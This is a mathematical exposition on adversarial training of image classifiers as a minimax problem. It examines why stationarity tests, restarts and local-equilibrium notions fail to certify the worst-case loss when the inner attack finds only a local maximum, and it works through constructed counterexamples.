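For CIFAR-10, the second term is large. Each side of the attacker's box has length 16/255, so its diagonal is D = (16/255)√3072 ≈ 3.48. The diagonal is this long because the box has 3,072 dimensions, even though no colour value moves by more than about 3% of its range. With ℓ = 1, the second term is about 6.0. An attack could therefore return an exactly stationary point with zero loss, and the bound would still allow a worst-case loss of about 6.0. By comparison, a network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

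The term shrinks with the square of the radius. At a radius of one pixel level it is 0.094, which would be a useful guarantee, but against an attacker too weak to be of much interest. At the usual radius of eight levels, the term is below 0.1 only if ℓ is below 0.017.

The gradient at ŷ can sharpen the bound a little. Suppose ŷ is a corner of the box and every slope points outwards. Bounding each coordinate separately gives

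φ(x) − f(x,ŷ) ≤ Σⱼ 2r·max(0, ℓr − |gⱼ|).

If every slope is at least ℓr in size, the right-hand side is zero and the corner is provably the global maximum. With ℓ = 1, this requires a slope of at least 0.031 in all 3,072 coordinates, so the tangent plane would drop by at least 6.0 from that corner to the opposite one. It seems unlikely that the loss is that sensitive to every background pixel.

Smoothness alone cannot give a better bound in general. If f = (ℓ/2)‖y − ŷ‖² and ŷ is a corner of the box, then c(ŷ) = 0 and the value gap is exactly ℓD²/2. To use the bound, a developer would also need a proven value of ℓ that holds over the whole box, and a network with ReLU kinks may not have one.

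### The first-order gap as a training tool

In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proposed using c to monitor adversarial training. They adapted it from the Frank–Wolfe gap, a classical stopping test, and named it the First-Order Stationary Condition for constrained optimization (FOSC).

They trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10-step PGD at radius 8/255, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the results into 20 groups by c, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with a lower c had lower accuracy and higher loss, roughly along a straight line. They also followed 20 attacks step by step. In these c fell steadily towards 0, while the losses levelled off at widely different heights. So c seems to be a good sign of whether a search has finished climbing. The height of the peak is another matter. (The spread of losses doesn't show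 that any search missed its maximum, because images differ in how bad their worst case is.)

In their training experiments, Wang and colleagues found that PGD reached a small c much more easily at epoch 10 of 120 than at epochs 60 and 100. They suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks, so they used the one-step fast gradient sign method for the first 20 epochs and PGD afterwards, and robustness improved. They then turned this into a schedule called Dynamic, in which PGD stops on an image once c falls below a threshold. The threshold drops linearly from 0.5 to 0 by epoch 100, after which the attack runs its full 10 steps.

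The table gives the accuracy of the 8-layer network in per cent. C&W is a 30-step PGD search on a different loss.

| Training | Clean images | One-step attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 66.31 | 48.65 | 44.39 | 40.02 | 36.33 |
| Dynamic | 72.17 | 52.81 | 48.06 | 42.40 | 37.26 |
| Difference | 5.86 | 4.16 | 3.67 | 2.38 | 0.93 |

The advantage shrinks as the test attack gets stronger. On a WideResNet, a much larger network, it was 2.9 points against 20-step PGD and 0.5 points against C&W. Accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

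Dynamic differs from the standard recipe only in accepting *less* converged attacks for the first 100 epochs. The first-order gap was smaller late in training, and Wang and colleagues attribute the improved robustness to this, but weaker attacks early on may have helped in some other way. The result is therefore not clear evidence that a smaller gap makes a network more robust.

### What the FOSC theorem assumes

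Wang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem. It assumes smooth gradients, a bounded variance σ² for the gradients from random batches, and that the loss is "locally μ-strongly concave" in the perturbation. Written out, the concavity assumption is

f(x,y₁) ≤ f(x,y₂) + ⟨∇_y f(x,y₂), y₁ − y₂⟩ − (μ/2)‖y₁ − y₂‖² for all y₁ and y₂ in the box.

"Locally" refers to the box around each image. The inequality holds for every pair of points in that box, so each box contains exactly one maximum, although the same paper describes the inner problem as nonconcave in general.

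Let K be the most that ∇_x f can change per unit of distance in y, and suppose every returned perturbation has c ≤ δ. With a suitable step size, after T steps,

average of E‖∇φ(xₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(LΔ/T) + 2K²δ/μ,

where Δ is φ(x₀) − min φ and L is a smoothness constant for φ. The second term shows what the concavity is for. Let y* be the true maximiser. Apply the assumption once with y₁ = y* and y₂ = ŷ, and once the other way round. Adding the two inequalities, and using the fact that no feasible move from y* increases f to first order, gives

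μ‖y* − ŷ‖² ≤ ⟨∇_y f(x,ŷ), y* − ŷ⟩ ≤ c(ŷ) ≤ δ.

So a small first-order gap puts ŷ within √(δ/μ) of the maximiser, and the gradient in x is then off by at most K√(δ/μ). Doubling the square of that bound gives the second term. In the ReLU example δ is 0, so this argument would make the outer gradient exact, but the outer gradient is 0 and the slope of φ is 2. The theorem is correct, but its assumption excludes cases like this one.

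Comparing c across networks is also unreliable because a tiny c may mean only that the network is very confident. Multiplying all the output scores of a two-class classifier by 10 changes no prediction on any input, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But if the correct class originally led by a margin of 2, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the original margin falls from 0.12 to about 0.00000002, and c falls by the same factor, nearly six million.

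Many attacks do not check stationarity. Two gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack, a standard package for testing robustness, stop after a fixed number of iterations. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran both for longer on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 from a subset of ImageNet, and recorded when each search found its best point. The default limit often stopped the search too early, and for some images even 500 or 1,000 iterations may not have been enough. Their solver reports an estimate of stationarity with each answer, so a user can at least see which searches have not finished.

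### Testing the curvature as well

A stationary point can be a saddle, and a test that also looks at curvature would catch that. Take three variables between −1 and 1, with

f(y) = ¼[(y₁ − y₂)² + (y₂ − y₃)² + (y₃ − y₁)²].

At ŷ = (1, −1, 0), f = 1.5. The first two coordinates are at the bounds their slopes push them towards, and the third has slope zero, so c = 0. But along the third coordinate f = 1.5 + y₃²/2, so moving y₃ either way raises f, up to its maximum of 2 at y₃ = ±1. A stationary point with an upward-curving direction is called a strict saddle.

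On the boundary of a set, it is less clear which directions a test should check. *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and Pollatos, 2026) uses two definitions from earlier work. SOSP1 checks only directions that don't change any coordinate already at its limit, while SOSP2 checks every direction that stays inside the set. For f = y² on the interval from 0 to 1, the point y = 0 passes SOSP1 because its only coordinate is at a limit, but it fails SOSP2 because moving inwards to y = 1 raises f from 0 to 1. In high dimensions, even checking whether a given point passes SOSP2 is coNP-hard.

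Their main result is that finding such a point is PLS-hard under either definition, even for two variables in a square and even with a promise that all nearly stationary points lie well away from the boundary. PLS is a class of local search problems in which each improving step is easy to find but the path to a local optimum may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in PLS. Finding an ordinary stationary point on a bounded set is in CLS, a subclass of PLS that researchers believe is smaller.

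Unless the two classes coincide, therefore, no efficiently computable update rule that varies continuously with the current point can guarantee that it stops only at points that pass. The function f = −(y² − 1)², which has peaks at −1 and 1 and a valley at 0, shows some of the difficulty. A rule that always steps uphill must go left from points just left of 0 and right from points just right of it, so if the rule is continuous, it must stay put at 0.

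This matters less for attacks than it may sound, because the hardness appears when the required accuracy can run to many digits. At moderate accuracy, some algorithms find an SOSP1 point in time polynomial in 1/ε.

The larger problem is that passing a curvature test does not by itself bound the value gap. In the ReLU example at x = 1, the point y = −0.5 has zero slope and zero curvature, so it satisfies both definitions with a value gap of 1. If the second derivatives of f change by at most ρ per unit of distance, a point with c = 0 and no upward curvature in any direction has a value gap of at most ρD³/6. For the CIFAR-10 box with ρ = 1, this bound is 7.0, which is no better than before.

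### Searching for the global maximum

The remaining option is to look for the global maximum directly. *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) gives a hard example for algorithms that learn about f only by querying its value, gradient and second derivatives. The example is a flat function in d dimensions with one smooth bump of radius 1 at a random place inside a ball of radius 6. (The paper states it for minimisation, with a dip.) Until a query lands on the bump, every answer is the same as for the flat function, so each query only rules out some of the bump's possible locations. An algorithm, even a randomised one, may need at least 2^d queries to get within half the bump's height of the maximum.

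Their ball is much larger than an attacker's box, but the same trick works inside the box. Pick one corner z of the CIFAR-10 box at random. Let t = ‖y − z‖ and define

- f = 0.5625 − t²/2 for t up to 0.75,
- f = (1.5 − t)²/2 for t between 0.75 and 1.5,
- f = 0 for larger t.

This function has ℓ = 1 and a peak of 0.56 at z. The centre of the box is 1.74 away from every corner, so the loss is flat around an attack that starts there. By Hoeffding's inequality, fewer than one corner in 10¹⁷⁰ is within 1.5 of any given point the attack might query. Even after 10¹⁵⁰ queries, the chance that any of them had landed on the bump would be below 10⁻²⁰.

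The function is contrived, and nobody has shown that trained networks contain anything like it. But it does show that smoothness at ℓ = 1 cannot rule out a value gap of 0.56 in the actual box, however many queries the attack can feasibly make.

An attacker who has the network's weights can do more than query it, but this does not remove the worst case either. The three-variable function above is an instance of Max-Cut, the problem of splitting the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Each vertex i has a variable yᵢ between −1 and 1, and the objective is the sum of ¼(yᵢ − yⱼ)² over the edges. The sum is convex in y, so it attains its maximum at some corner of the cube, and at any corner it equals the number of edges between the two groups. The graph in the example is a triangle, and the best split cuts two of its three edges.

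Max-Cut is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. So maximising a nonconcave quadratic exactly over a cube is also NP-hard, even when the whole formula is known. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite a proof that it is also NP-hard to compute exactly how close any perturbation in the box comes to changing a ReLU network's prediction. Exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

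### How close an efficient algorithm can get

A max-oracle is allowed an error, so the question is how close a fast algorithm can get to the maximum. For quadratics over a cube, the sharpest limits used to depend on the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. The conjecture was that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all constraints can hold at once from games in which almost none can. As late as August 2026, *Sharp Hardness for MAX-3-CUT and Quantum MAX-CUT* (2026) listed the optimal limits for Max-Cut and for Grothendieck's inequality, the bilinear case below, among the results that relied on it.

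An OpenAI model's proof of the conjecture came out in October 2026, along with a computer-checked version (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Limits that assumed the conjecture are therefore now NP-hardness results. For Max-Cut, OpenAI also released a direct proof that does not rely on the conjecture.

In the table, a factor of 1.5 means the true maximum may be up to 1.5 times what the algorithm finds. The Max-Cut limits come from *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) and the others from *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (2011).

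| Maximise over the cube | Factor that efficient algorithms achieve | NP-hard to beat, before the proof | NP-hard to beat, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | 1.138 | 1.063 | 1.138 |
| Any convex quadratic form | π/2 ≈ 1.571 | 1.063 | π/2 ≈ 1.571 |
| Bilinear form, Σ aᵢⱼyᵢzⱼ | K_G | 1.083 | K_G |

K_G is Grothendieck's constant, which lies between 1.57 and 1.783. In all three rows, the limit now matches the best algorithm's guarantee. For convex quadratic forms, this limit means that no polynomial-time search can guarantee a value gap below 36% of the maximum on every instance, unless P = NP.

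For quadratic forms with no squared terms and otherwise arbitrary coefficients, the best known approximation factor grows like log n, where n is the number of variables. *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* gives a hardness limit of (log n)^γ for any γ below 1/6, assuming that NP has no algorithms that run in slightly more than polynomial time. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. The result does not use the Unique Games Conjecture, so the proof of that conjecture does not turn it into an NP-hardness result.

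The difficulty also depends on the shape of Y. Over a Euclidean ball, the maximum of any quadratic form, concave or not, is easy to compute from its largest eigenvalue. All these limits are also worst-case. They don't imply that the loss of a particular trained network is hard to maximise, only that any guarantee has to use something more specific than the fact that the objective is quadratic or the network uses ReLUs.

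### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The returned point ŷ gives only a lower bound, f(x,ŷ), on φ(x), which anyone can check by running the network once on the perturbed input. Bounding the value gap also requires a proven upper bound U on φ(x). The gap is then at most U − f(x,ŷ).

In the triangle example, the corner (1, −1, 1) has value 2, which is the lower bound. For an upper bound, rewrite the function as

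f(y) = ¼[3(y₁² + y₂² + y₃²) − (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)²].

The squares add up to at most 3 and the subtracted term is never negative, so f is at most 9/4 anywhere in the cube. The value gap at the corner is therefore at most 0.25. Some corner attains the maximum and f is a whole number at every corner, so the gap is actually zero, which no gradient at the returned point could have shown.

The algorithms in the table find upper bounds in a more general way, by replacing each yᵢ with a unit vector and each product with an inner product. This allows more choices, so the new maximum is at least as high as the old one. It can be computed in polynomial time by semidefinite programming. For the triangle, the new maximum is again 9/4, reached by three vectors at 120 degrees to each other.

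For networks, Melis and colleagues write the same relation as a chain: the loss under an attack is at most the true worst-case loss, which is at most a certified bound. A verifier can compute a simple certified bound by passing the whole box through the network layer by layer, keeping a range of possible values for every unit. A longer attack can raise the lower bound, but the upper bound requires a calculation that covers every point of the box.

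## What happens to the outer minimisation when the inner search stops at a local maximum?

In the ReLU example, the search returned a stationary point where the outer gradient was zero, so training stalled. Liang and colleagues use the same function to warn that a suboptimal inner solution can give a useless outer direction. A local maximum can do more damage, because the outer steps may look normal while moving the weights away from the optimum.

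### A problem with two peaks

Let y lie between −2 and 2, and let

f(x,y) = (1 − w)(x − 1)² + w[(x + 1)² + 1] − 4(1 − y²)², with w = (2 + 3y − y³)/4.

This is simpler than it looks. The weight w stays between 0 and 1 for every allowed y, so the first two terms are a weighted average of two losses, (x − 1)² and (x + 1)² + 1. The last term is a penalty that vanishes only at y = −1 and y = 1. At y = −1 the weight is 0 and f equals the first loss. At y = 1 the weight is 1 and f equals the second. An average never exceeds the larger of its parts, and the penalty only lowers it, so

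φ(x) = max{(x − 1)², (x + 1)² + 1}.

The two curves cross at x = −1/4, where both equal 1.5625. φ decreases in x to the left of the crossing and increases to the right, so 1.5625 is the lowest worst-case loss any x can attain.

The slope in y factorises:

∂f/∂y = (1 − y²)[16y + ¾(4x + 1)].

The derivative in y is zero at the two peaks and at y = −3(4x + 1)/64. For x between about −5.6 and 5.1, this third point is a valley between the peaks. Ascent in small steps ends at y = −1 if it starts to the left of the valley and at y = 1 if it starts to the right.

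Suppose the attack always starts at y = −0.5. For every x below about 2.4, this starting point is to the left of the valley, so the attack returns ŷ = −1 and the outer gradient is 2(x − 1). The table shows training from the best possible x with an outer step size of 0.1.

| Outer steps | x | Loss at ŷ | Worst-case loss φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
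| 2 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 3.53 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 4.48 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The developer sees the loss fall to 0, while the true worst case more than triples. This is consistent with the convergence theorem for max-oracles, because the theorem's error floor grows with the value gap. Here the gap is 4x + 1, which rises from 0 to 5 during training.

Mądry and colleagues take the steady fall in training loss on attacked images as a sign that they are solving the original minimax problem. In the table, that loss falls and φ rises at every step.

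### No local test reveals the error

The first-order gap is exactly 0 throughout, because the factor 1 − y² is 0 at y = −1 for every x. Checking the curvature doesn't expose the problem either. At (1, −1) the slope in x is zero, the second derivative is 2 in x and −24.5 in y, and the mixed derivative is 0. The point is therefore a strict local minimum in x and a strict local maximum in y, which also makes it a local minimax point.

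The correct solution, x = −1/4, also fails the same test. The slope in x there is −2.5 at y = −1 and 1.5 at y = 1, so neither pair is stationary. The minimum of φ is at a kink because decreasing x raises the peak at y = −1, while increasing x raises the peak at y = 1.

One evaluation of the loss at (1, 1), where f is 5, would reveal the mistake, but it is hard to know in advance which point to evaluate.

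### Restarting the search

The obvious remedy is to start the ascent from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss. Zhao gives the usual reason, that one failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

A peak's basin is the set of starts that lead to it. At x = 1 the valley is at y ≈ −0.23, so the basin of the wrong peak covers about 44% of the interval from −2 to 2. Five independent uniform starts all land in it with probability 0.44⁵, or about 1.7%, so restarts work for a problem this small.

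It matters that the restarts happen within each outer step, because averaging over starts is a different objective from taking the maximum. Mądry and colleagues see no benefit in several starts per batch, since each image gets a fresh start the next time training reaches it, but there is a benefit in the two-peak example. With one random start per step, x follows the average of the gradients at the two peaks, weighted by the sizes of their basins. That average is zero at x ≈ −0.02, where φ is 1.96. If the attack tries two starts per step and keeps the better one, the average step pushes x towards −1/4 from both sides.

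A search that continues from its previous answer has the opposite problem. Once it reaches y = −1, it stays there for every x below 5.1.

### Twenty coordinates

If y has 20 coordinates, each between −2 and 2, and the total loss is the sum of f(x,yᵢ) over them, then at x = 1 a random start lands in the global maximum's basin in every coordinate with probability 0.559²⁰, about 9 in a million. A 95% chance of at least one such start would take about 340,000 random starts.

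The attack can avoid that difficulty because the problem is separable, with one term in the sum for each coordinate. It can keep the best value found for each coordinate and combine them afterwards. Ten starts then find all 20 right peaks with probability 99.4%. A batch of training images is separable in the same way, so an attack should keep the best perturbation for each image separately, and the size of the batch then does no harm.

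The pixels within one image are another matter, since the network mixes them. To see what interaction can do, replace w by the product W = w(y₁)w(y₂)···w(y₂₀) and apply the penalty to every coordinate:

f(x,y) = (1 − W)(x − 1)² + W[(x + 1)² + 1] − 4 Σᵢ (1 − yᵢ²)².

The worst-case loss φ is the same as before, but at x = 1 the loss now has 2²⁰ local maxima, one for each way of setting all the coordinates to −1 or 1. The one with every coordinate at 1 has loss 5, and the other 1,048,575 have loss 0. A search that sets 19 of the 20 coordinates to 1 returns the same loss as one that sets none of them to 1, so there are no partial successes to combine.

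A random start reaches the high peak with a probability between 1 and 9 in a million. With 1,000 starts at every outer step, the attack would find it in less than 1% of steps, and x would hover at 0.98 or above, with φ at 4.9 or more. Even 100,000 starts would miss it with probability at least 42%. Mądry and colleagues ran that many on each of a few images to measure the spread of losses at local maxima, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values. The function here is contrived, and the problem may be much less severe in trained networks.

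### The smaller-set argument

Mądry and colleagues defend training on local maxima theoretically. They concede that PGD does not find global maximisers, but one can always choose a subset Y′ of Y in which the returned local maximum is global. By Danskin's theorem applied to Y′, the training step is then a descent direction for the worst-case loss of an attacker confined to Y′. This relies on the corollary that fails at ties, but the corollary holds when the maximiser in Y′ is unique. They infer that the theorem's conclusions still hold for their problem.

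The argument holds for Y′ in the two-peak example. With the attack starting at y = −0.5, take Y′ to be the interval from −2 to −0.5. At every x that training visits, the loss has its only global maximiser over Y′ at y = −1, so the worst-case loss over Y′ is (x − 1)². Training lowers this loss at every step and brings it to 0.

The argument fails in the step from Y′ back to Y because it does not limit the loss outside Y′. Mądry and colleagues add that each step at least lowers the loss at the adversarial example it uses, and they count that as progress towards a robust model. As x moves from −1/4 to 1, the loss at y = −1 falls by 1.56, but the loss at y = 1 rises by 3.44.

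The defence would work if every local maximum that PGD might return were nearly as high as the global maximum. Their measurements suggest that this holds for the networks they tried. But then PGD would be a max-oracle on the whole of Y, and Y′ would be unnecessary.

There is a second difficulty, which is that Y′ can change with x. Move the attack's start to y = −0.1. The valley passes this point at x ≈ 0.283. Below that value the attack returns −1 and the outer step increases x. Above it, the attack returns 1 and the outer step decreases x. With a step size of 0.1, one stretch of training looks like this:

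| x | Peak returned | (x − 1)² | (x + 1)² + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.270 | y = −1 | 0.53 | 2.61 |
| 0.416 | y = 1 | 0.34 | 3.01 |
| 0.133 | y = −1 | 0.75 | 2.28 |

The argument is correct that each step lowers the loss on its own smaller set, but the next step uses a different set and undoes the progress. If the step size shrinks over time, x settles at 0.283, where φ is 2.65 and still has a slope of 2.57. This is the weight at which the attack's starting point changes basin, and neither loss has a minimum there.

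With an exact oracle and a fixed step size, x would also oscillate, but around −1/4, and shrinking the steps would then bring x to the true minimum.

### Jumps in the loss that the attack reaches

Plot the loss at the returned point against x, with the start at −0.1, and it jumps from 0.51 to 2.65 at x = 0.283. Yet f is a polynomial and φ is continuous. Mangoubi and Vishnoi give another example,

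f(x,y) = cos(x + y) sin(2x + 2y) − e^(−x²), with y unrestricted.

The worst-case loss is 0.77 − e^(−x²), which is smooth. But when x + y is between −2.52 and −0.62, an uphill path from y ends at a local maximum below the global one. If a tiny change in x moves x + y across either limit, the loss the path reaches changes by 0.77.

In *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries*, Fiez, Jin and colleagues (2021) point out that the loss an algorithm reaches need not be continuous in x, even when f is smooth. With a fixed number of plain ascent steps it is continuous, so the apparent jump is a steep but continuous change. They bound how fast the returned y can change with x by (1 + αL)^T, where T is the number of steps, α the step size and L the smoothness constant of f. For concave f, the bound is only αLT.

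In the two-peak example, after 100 ascent steps of size 0.01, the returned y moves about 460,000 times as fast as x at the crossing, so it effectively jumps. Fiez and colleagues believe that exponential growth is rare in practice. When they trained a small network on MNIST, the gradient of the reached loss did not grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### How basin switching can cause cycles

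With two weights, x₁ and x₂, switching can make training loop. Suppose there are four peaks, with losses x₁, x₂, −x₁ and −x₂. Then φ is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, which is lowest at the origin. On the right-hand side of the square with corners at (±1, ±1), the highest peak has loss x₁, so an exact oracle would push the weights left, towards the origin.

Now suppose the attack returns the wrong peak on each side:

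- on the right, the peak with loss −x₂, so the weights move up;
- on the top, the peak with loss x₁, so they move left;
- on the left, the peak with loss x₂, so they move down;
- on the bottom, the peak with loss −x₁, so they move right.

The weights travel round the square indefinitely. A smooth f can produce this because the slopes near the attack's starting point determine which basin it ends up in, and those slopes need not depend on the heights of the peaks. Along each side, the loss at the returned point falls by 2. At the corner, the attack switches peaks and the loss jumps back up by 2. Meanwhile, φ stays at 1. Smaller steps don't help, because they only make the weights follow the square more closely.

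Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, explain why improving moves cannot form a loop in ordinary minimisation. If both players want to lower the same function, every improving move lowers it, so a path of these moves can never return to its start. If one player wants to raise the function instead, its value goes up and down along the path. The path can then return to its start, and we can learn little from the value at a point about how far along the path that point lies.

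Some methods rule out cycling. In *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023) present a method that uses second derivatives and prove that it always converges to a local equilibrium from a suitable start. Mangoubi and Vishnoi continue the ascent from the last y and accept a change in x only if it lowers the loss the ascent then reaches, so that loss falls steadily. Neither property would have helped in the two-peak example, because (1, −1) is a local equilibrium and a rule that lowers the loss reached from y = −1 leads straight to x = 1.

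### Keeping several peaks in view

Both peaks are needed to hold x at −1/4, so the outer step could use both, as DDi does with tied global maximisers. Robust engineering design has similar methods. *BONSAI* (2025) describes one that runs several local searches, then solves a small convex problem to find a direction that leads away from all the bad points found. *ARRTOC* (2023) runs n + 1 ascents from different starting points, where n is the number of design variables, and keeps a history of earlier evaluations.

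*EXOTIC* (2025) shows that when f is convex in x, as it is in the two-peak example, one can recast the minimax problem as a search for the n + 1 inner points that together force the highest loss. In this example n + 1 is 2, and two points are needed because −1 and 1 together force a loss of at least 1.5625, whereas no single y forces more than 1.

Finding those points still requires a global search. *BONSAI* notes that the method it describes remains local and needs many evaluations. Running n + 1 ascents per image is infeasible for a network with millions of weights.

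Remembering every earlier attack does not solve the problem either. *A note on semi-infinite program bounding methods* (Harwood, 2019) studies a method that adds each bad point it finds to a list and minimises against the whole list, which gives a lower bound on the true minimum. The paper gives a counterexample to an earlier claim that these bounds still converge when the inner search is only approximate. In the two-peak example with the start at −0.5, the list only ever contains y = −1, so the lower bound stays at 0, while the true minimum is 1.5625.

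## Which notions of a solution still make sense?

In the two-peak example, training ended at a pair that passed every local test, although the worst-case loss there was 5 and could have been 1.5625. A proof that a method converges is therefore worth only as much as the kind of point it converges to. The ideal is a global minimax point, a pair (x*, y*) in which y* is a global maximum of f(x*,·) and x* is a global minimum of φ:

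f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ max over y′ in Y of f(x,y′), for every x in X and y in Y.

A global minimax point exists whenever f is continuous and X and Y are compact. Jiang and Chen, in *Optimality Conditions for Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems and Generative Adversarial Networks*, extend this to some unbounded sets. They require a level u for which the set of x with φ(x) ≤ u is nonempty and bounded and, for each x in that set, a level l for which the set of y with f(x,y) ≥ l is also nonempty and bounded. But finding a global minimax point is NP-hard in general, so researchers use weaker notions of a solution.

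### Near-stationarity of φ

Gradient descent with a max-oracle gets close to nearly stationary points of φ, which we can recognise by a small gradient of the Moreau envelope. If f is smooth and both sets are compact, a stationary point always exists, because φ is continuous and therefore has a minimiser. (If the minimiser is on the boundary of X, "stationary" means that no feasible move lowers φ to first order.)

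This notion is about φ itself, which is what the developer cares about, but it is hard to check. The subgradients of φ at x come from the global maximisers at x, and a search that misses some of them can make a stationary point look non-stationary, or the reverse. For f = 0.2xy − cos y at x = 0, the two tied humps at y = π and y = −π have gradients in x of 0.63 and −0.63. Zero lies between them, so x = 0 is stationary. A developer who has found only the hump at π sees a slope of 0.63 and concludes that x should decrease. In the ReLU example, the search made the opposite error, because the gradient at the returned point was 0 while φ had a slope of 2.

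### First-order stationarity of the pair

One way to avoid the global search is to test x and y together, at the pair the method has actually reached. A pair (x*, y*) is a first-order stationary point of the min-max problem if

⟨∇_x f(x*,y*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X, and ⟨∇_y f(x*,y*), y − y*⟩ ≤ 0 for every y in Y.

Checking whether a pair is stationary takes only one gradient in each variable. If the sets X and Y are compact and convex and f has continuous gradients, a stationary pair always exists. One projected gradient step in each variable, down in x and up in y, defines a continuous map from X × Y to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has a fixed point, which is a stationary pair.

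If f is concave in y, then y* is a global maximum and x* is a stationary point of φ. Without concavity, stationarity of the pair implies nothing about φ. An example is the function f = y² − 2xy, with both variables between −1 and 1, which Jin and colleagues use for another purpose. For fixed x, f is convex in y, so its maximum is at one end of the range and φ(x) = 1 + 2|x|. The stationary pairs are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first has the best possible x, with φ = 1, and the other two have the worst, with φ = 3. In all three, y is at a *minimum* of f(x,·), so the attacker has picked the least harmful perturbation.

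### Local Nash equilibrium

A local Nash equilibrium excludes that kind of failure by requiring that neither player can gain from a small move while the other stays still. Formally, there is a δ > 0 such that

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ f(x,y*)

whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. For a twice-differentiable f and a pair in the interior, both gradients must be zero, f must not curve downwards in x, and it must not curve upwards in y. If the gradients are zero and the curvature is strictly upwards in every x direction and strictly downwards in every y direction, the pair is certainly a local Nash equilibrium.

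A local Nash equilibrium need not exist, even for very simple functions. One example is f(x, y) = sin(x + y), minimised over x and maximised over y, with both variables free. Both first derivatives equal cos(x + y), so f is either 1 or −1 at every stationary point. Where f = 1, any small change in x lowers it, and where f = −1, any small change in y raises it, so no stationary point is a local Nash equilibrium. The minimax problem still has solutions, since φ(x) = max_y f(x, y) = 1 for every x and so every x is optimal.

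Allowing the players to randomise restores the existence of an equilibrium. If the first player chooses x = 0 or x = π with equal probability, and the attacker must choose y before x is drawn, the average loss is ½ sin y + ½ sin(y + π) = 0 for every y. Jin and colleagues cite Glicksberg's theorem that continuous games on compact sets always have a randomised equilibrium. They also show that the first player can approximate it by drawing uniformly from N fixed choices of x, with N of order d(LD/ε)² log(LD/ε). Here d is the dimension of y, L is the Lipschitz constant, D bounds the diameters of both sets and ε is the accuracy. For a classifier, this would mean training N networks jointly, and the attacker would still have to globally maximise a nonconcave function, the average loss of all N networks.

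The second published example has a unique best x and still no local Nash equilibrium. Let

f(x,y) = −x² + 5xy − y², with x and y between −1 and 1.

For fixed x, the best y is 5x/2 if that lies in the range, and the nearer endpoint otherwise. Jiang and Chen show that φ(x) = 21x²/4 when |x| is at most 2/5, and −x² + 5|x| − 1 beyond that. Both pieces increase with |x|, so x = 0 is the unique minimiser, and the attacker's best response to it is y = 0. But with y held at 0, the loss is −x², so moving x in either direction lowers it. No other pair is both a local minimum in x and a local maximum in y. Since f is strictly concave in x, a local minimum in x has to be at −1 or 1. If x = 1, the attacker's only local maximum is y = 1, where the slope in x is 3, so decreasing x lowers the loss. By symmetry, x = −1 fails too.

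### Local minimax points

The origin fails in that example because the definition keeps y still while x moves. An attacker who sees the finished network would respond. Jin and colleagues build the response into their definition. A pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every δ up to δ₀,

f(x*,y) ≤ f(x*,y*) ≤ max over ‖y′ − y*‖ ≤ h(δ) of f(x,y′)

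whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. The left inequality makes y* a local maximum. The right one lets the attacker answer a move of size δ with a move of size h(δ), the response radius, and requires that the answer bring the loss back to at least its old value. Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point, with h = 0.

At the origin of f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², moving x to 0.1 lowers f to −0.01. If y then moves to 0.25, f rises to 0.0525. In general, moving y to y′ = cx makes f equal to (−1 + 5c − c²)x², which is nonnegative once c reaches about 0.21. So h(δ) = 0.21δ is enough, and the origin is a local minimax point. Every point where sin(x + y) = 1 is also a local minimax point of that function, with h(δ) = δ, because y can exactly cancel any move of x.

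The condition h(δ) → 0 makes the notion local. In 1974 Evtushenko had proposed a similar notion, a pair that is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood of itself, but whether a pair meets that definition can depend on values of f far away. Jin and colleagues show this with f = 0.2xy − cos y, for which the global minimax points are (0, π) and (0, −π). The pair (0, −π) qualifies on the full range of y, but not when y is restricted to between −2π and 0. The restriction removes the hump at y = π, a distance of 2π from the pair, which had prevented the maximum over y from falling as x increased.

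These two pairs are the third published example because they are global minimax points but not stationary. The slope in y is 0 at both, but the slope in x is 0.2y = ±0.63. In contrast, every local minimax point in the interior has zero slope in x. Suppose x moves by a small u and the attacker's best nearby answer is y* + v. The loss at the new pair is at least f(x*, y*), which is at least f(x*, y* + v). So moving x by u, with y at y* + v, does not lower f. As u shrinks, v shrinks too, so the slope of f at (x*, y*) cannot be negative in any direction u and must be zero. This argument fails at (0, −π) because the attacker's best answer to a small increase in x is on the other hump, so v does not shrink with u.

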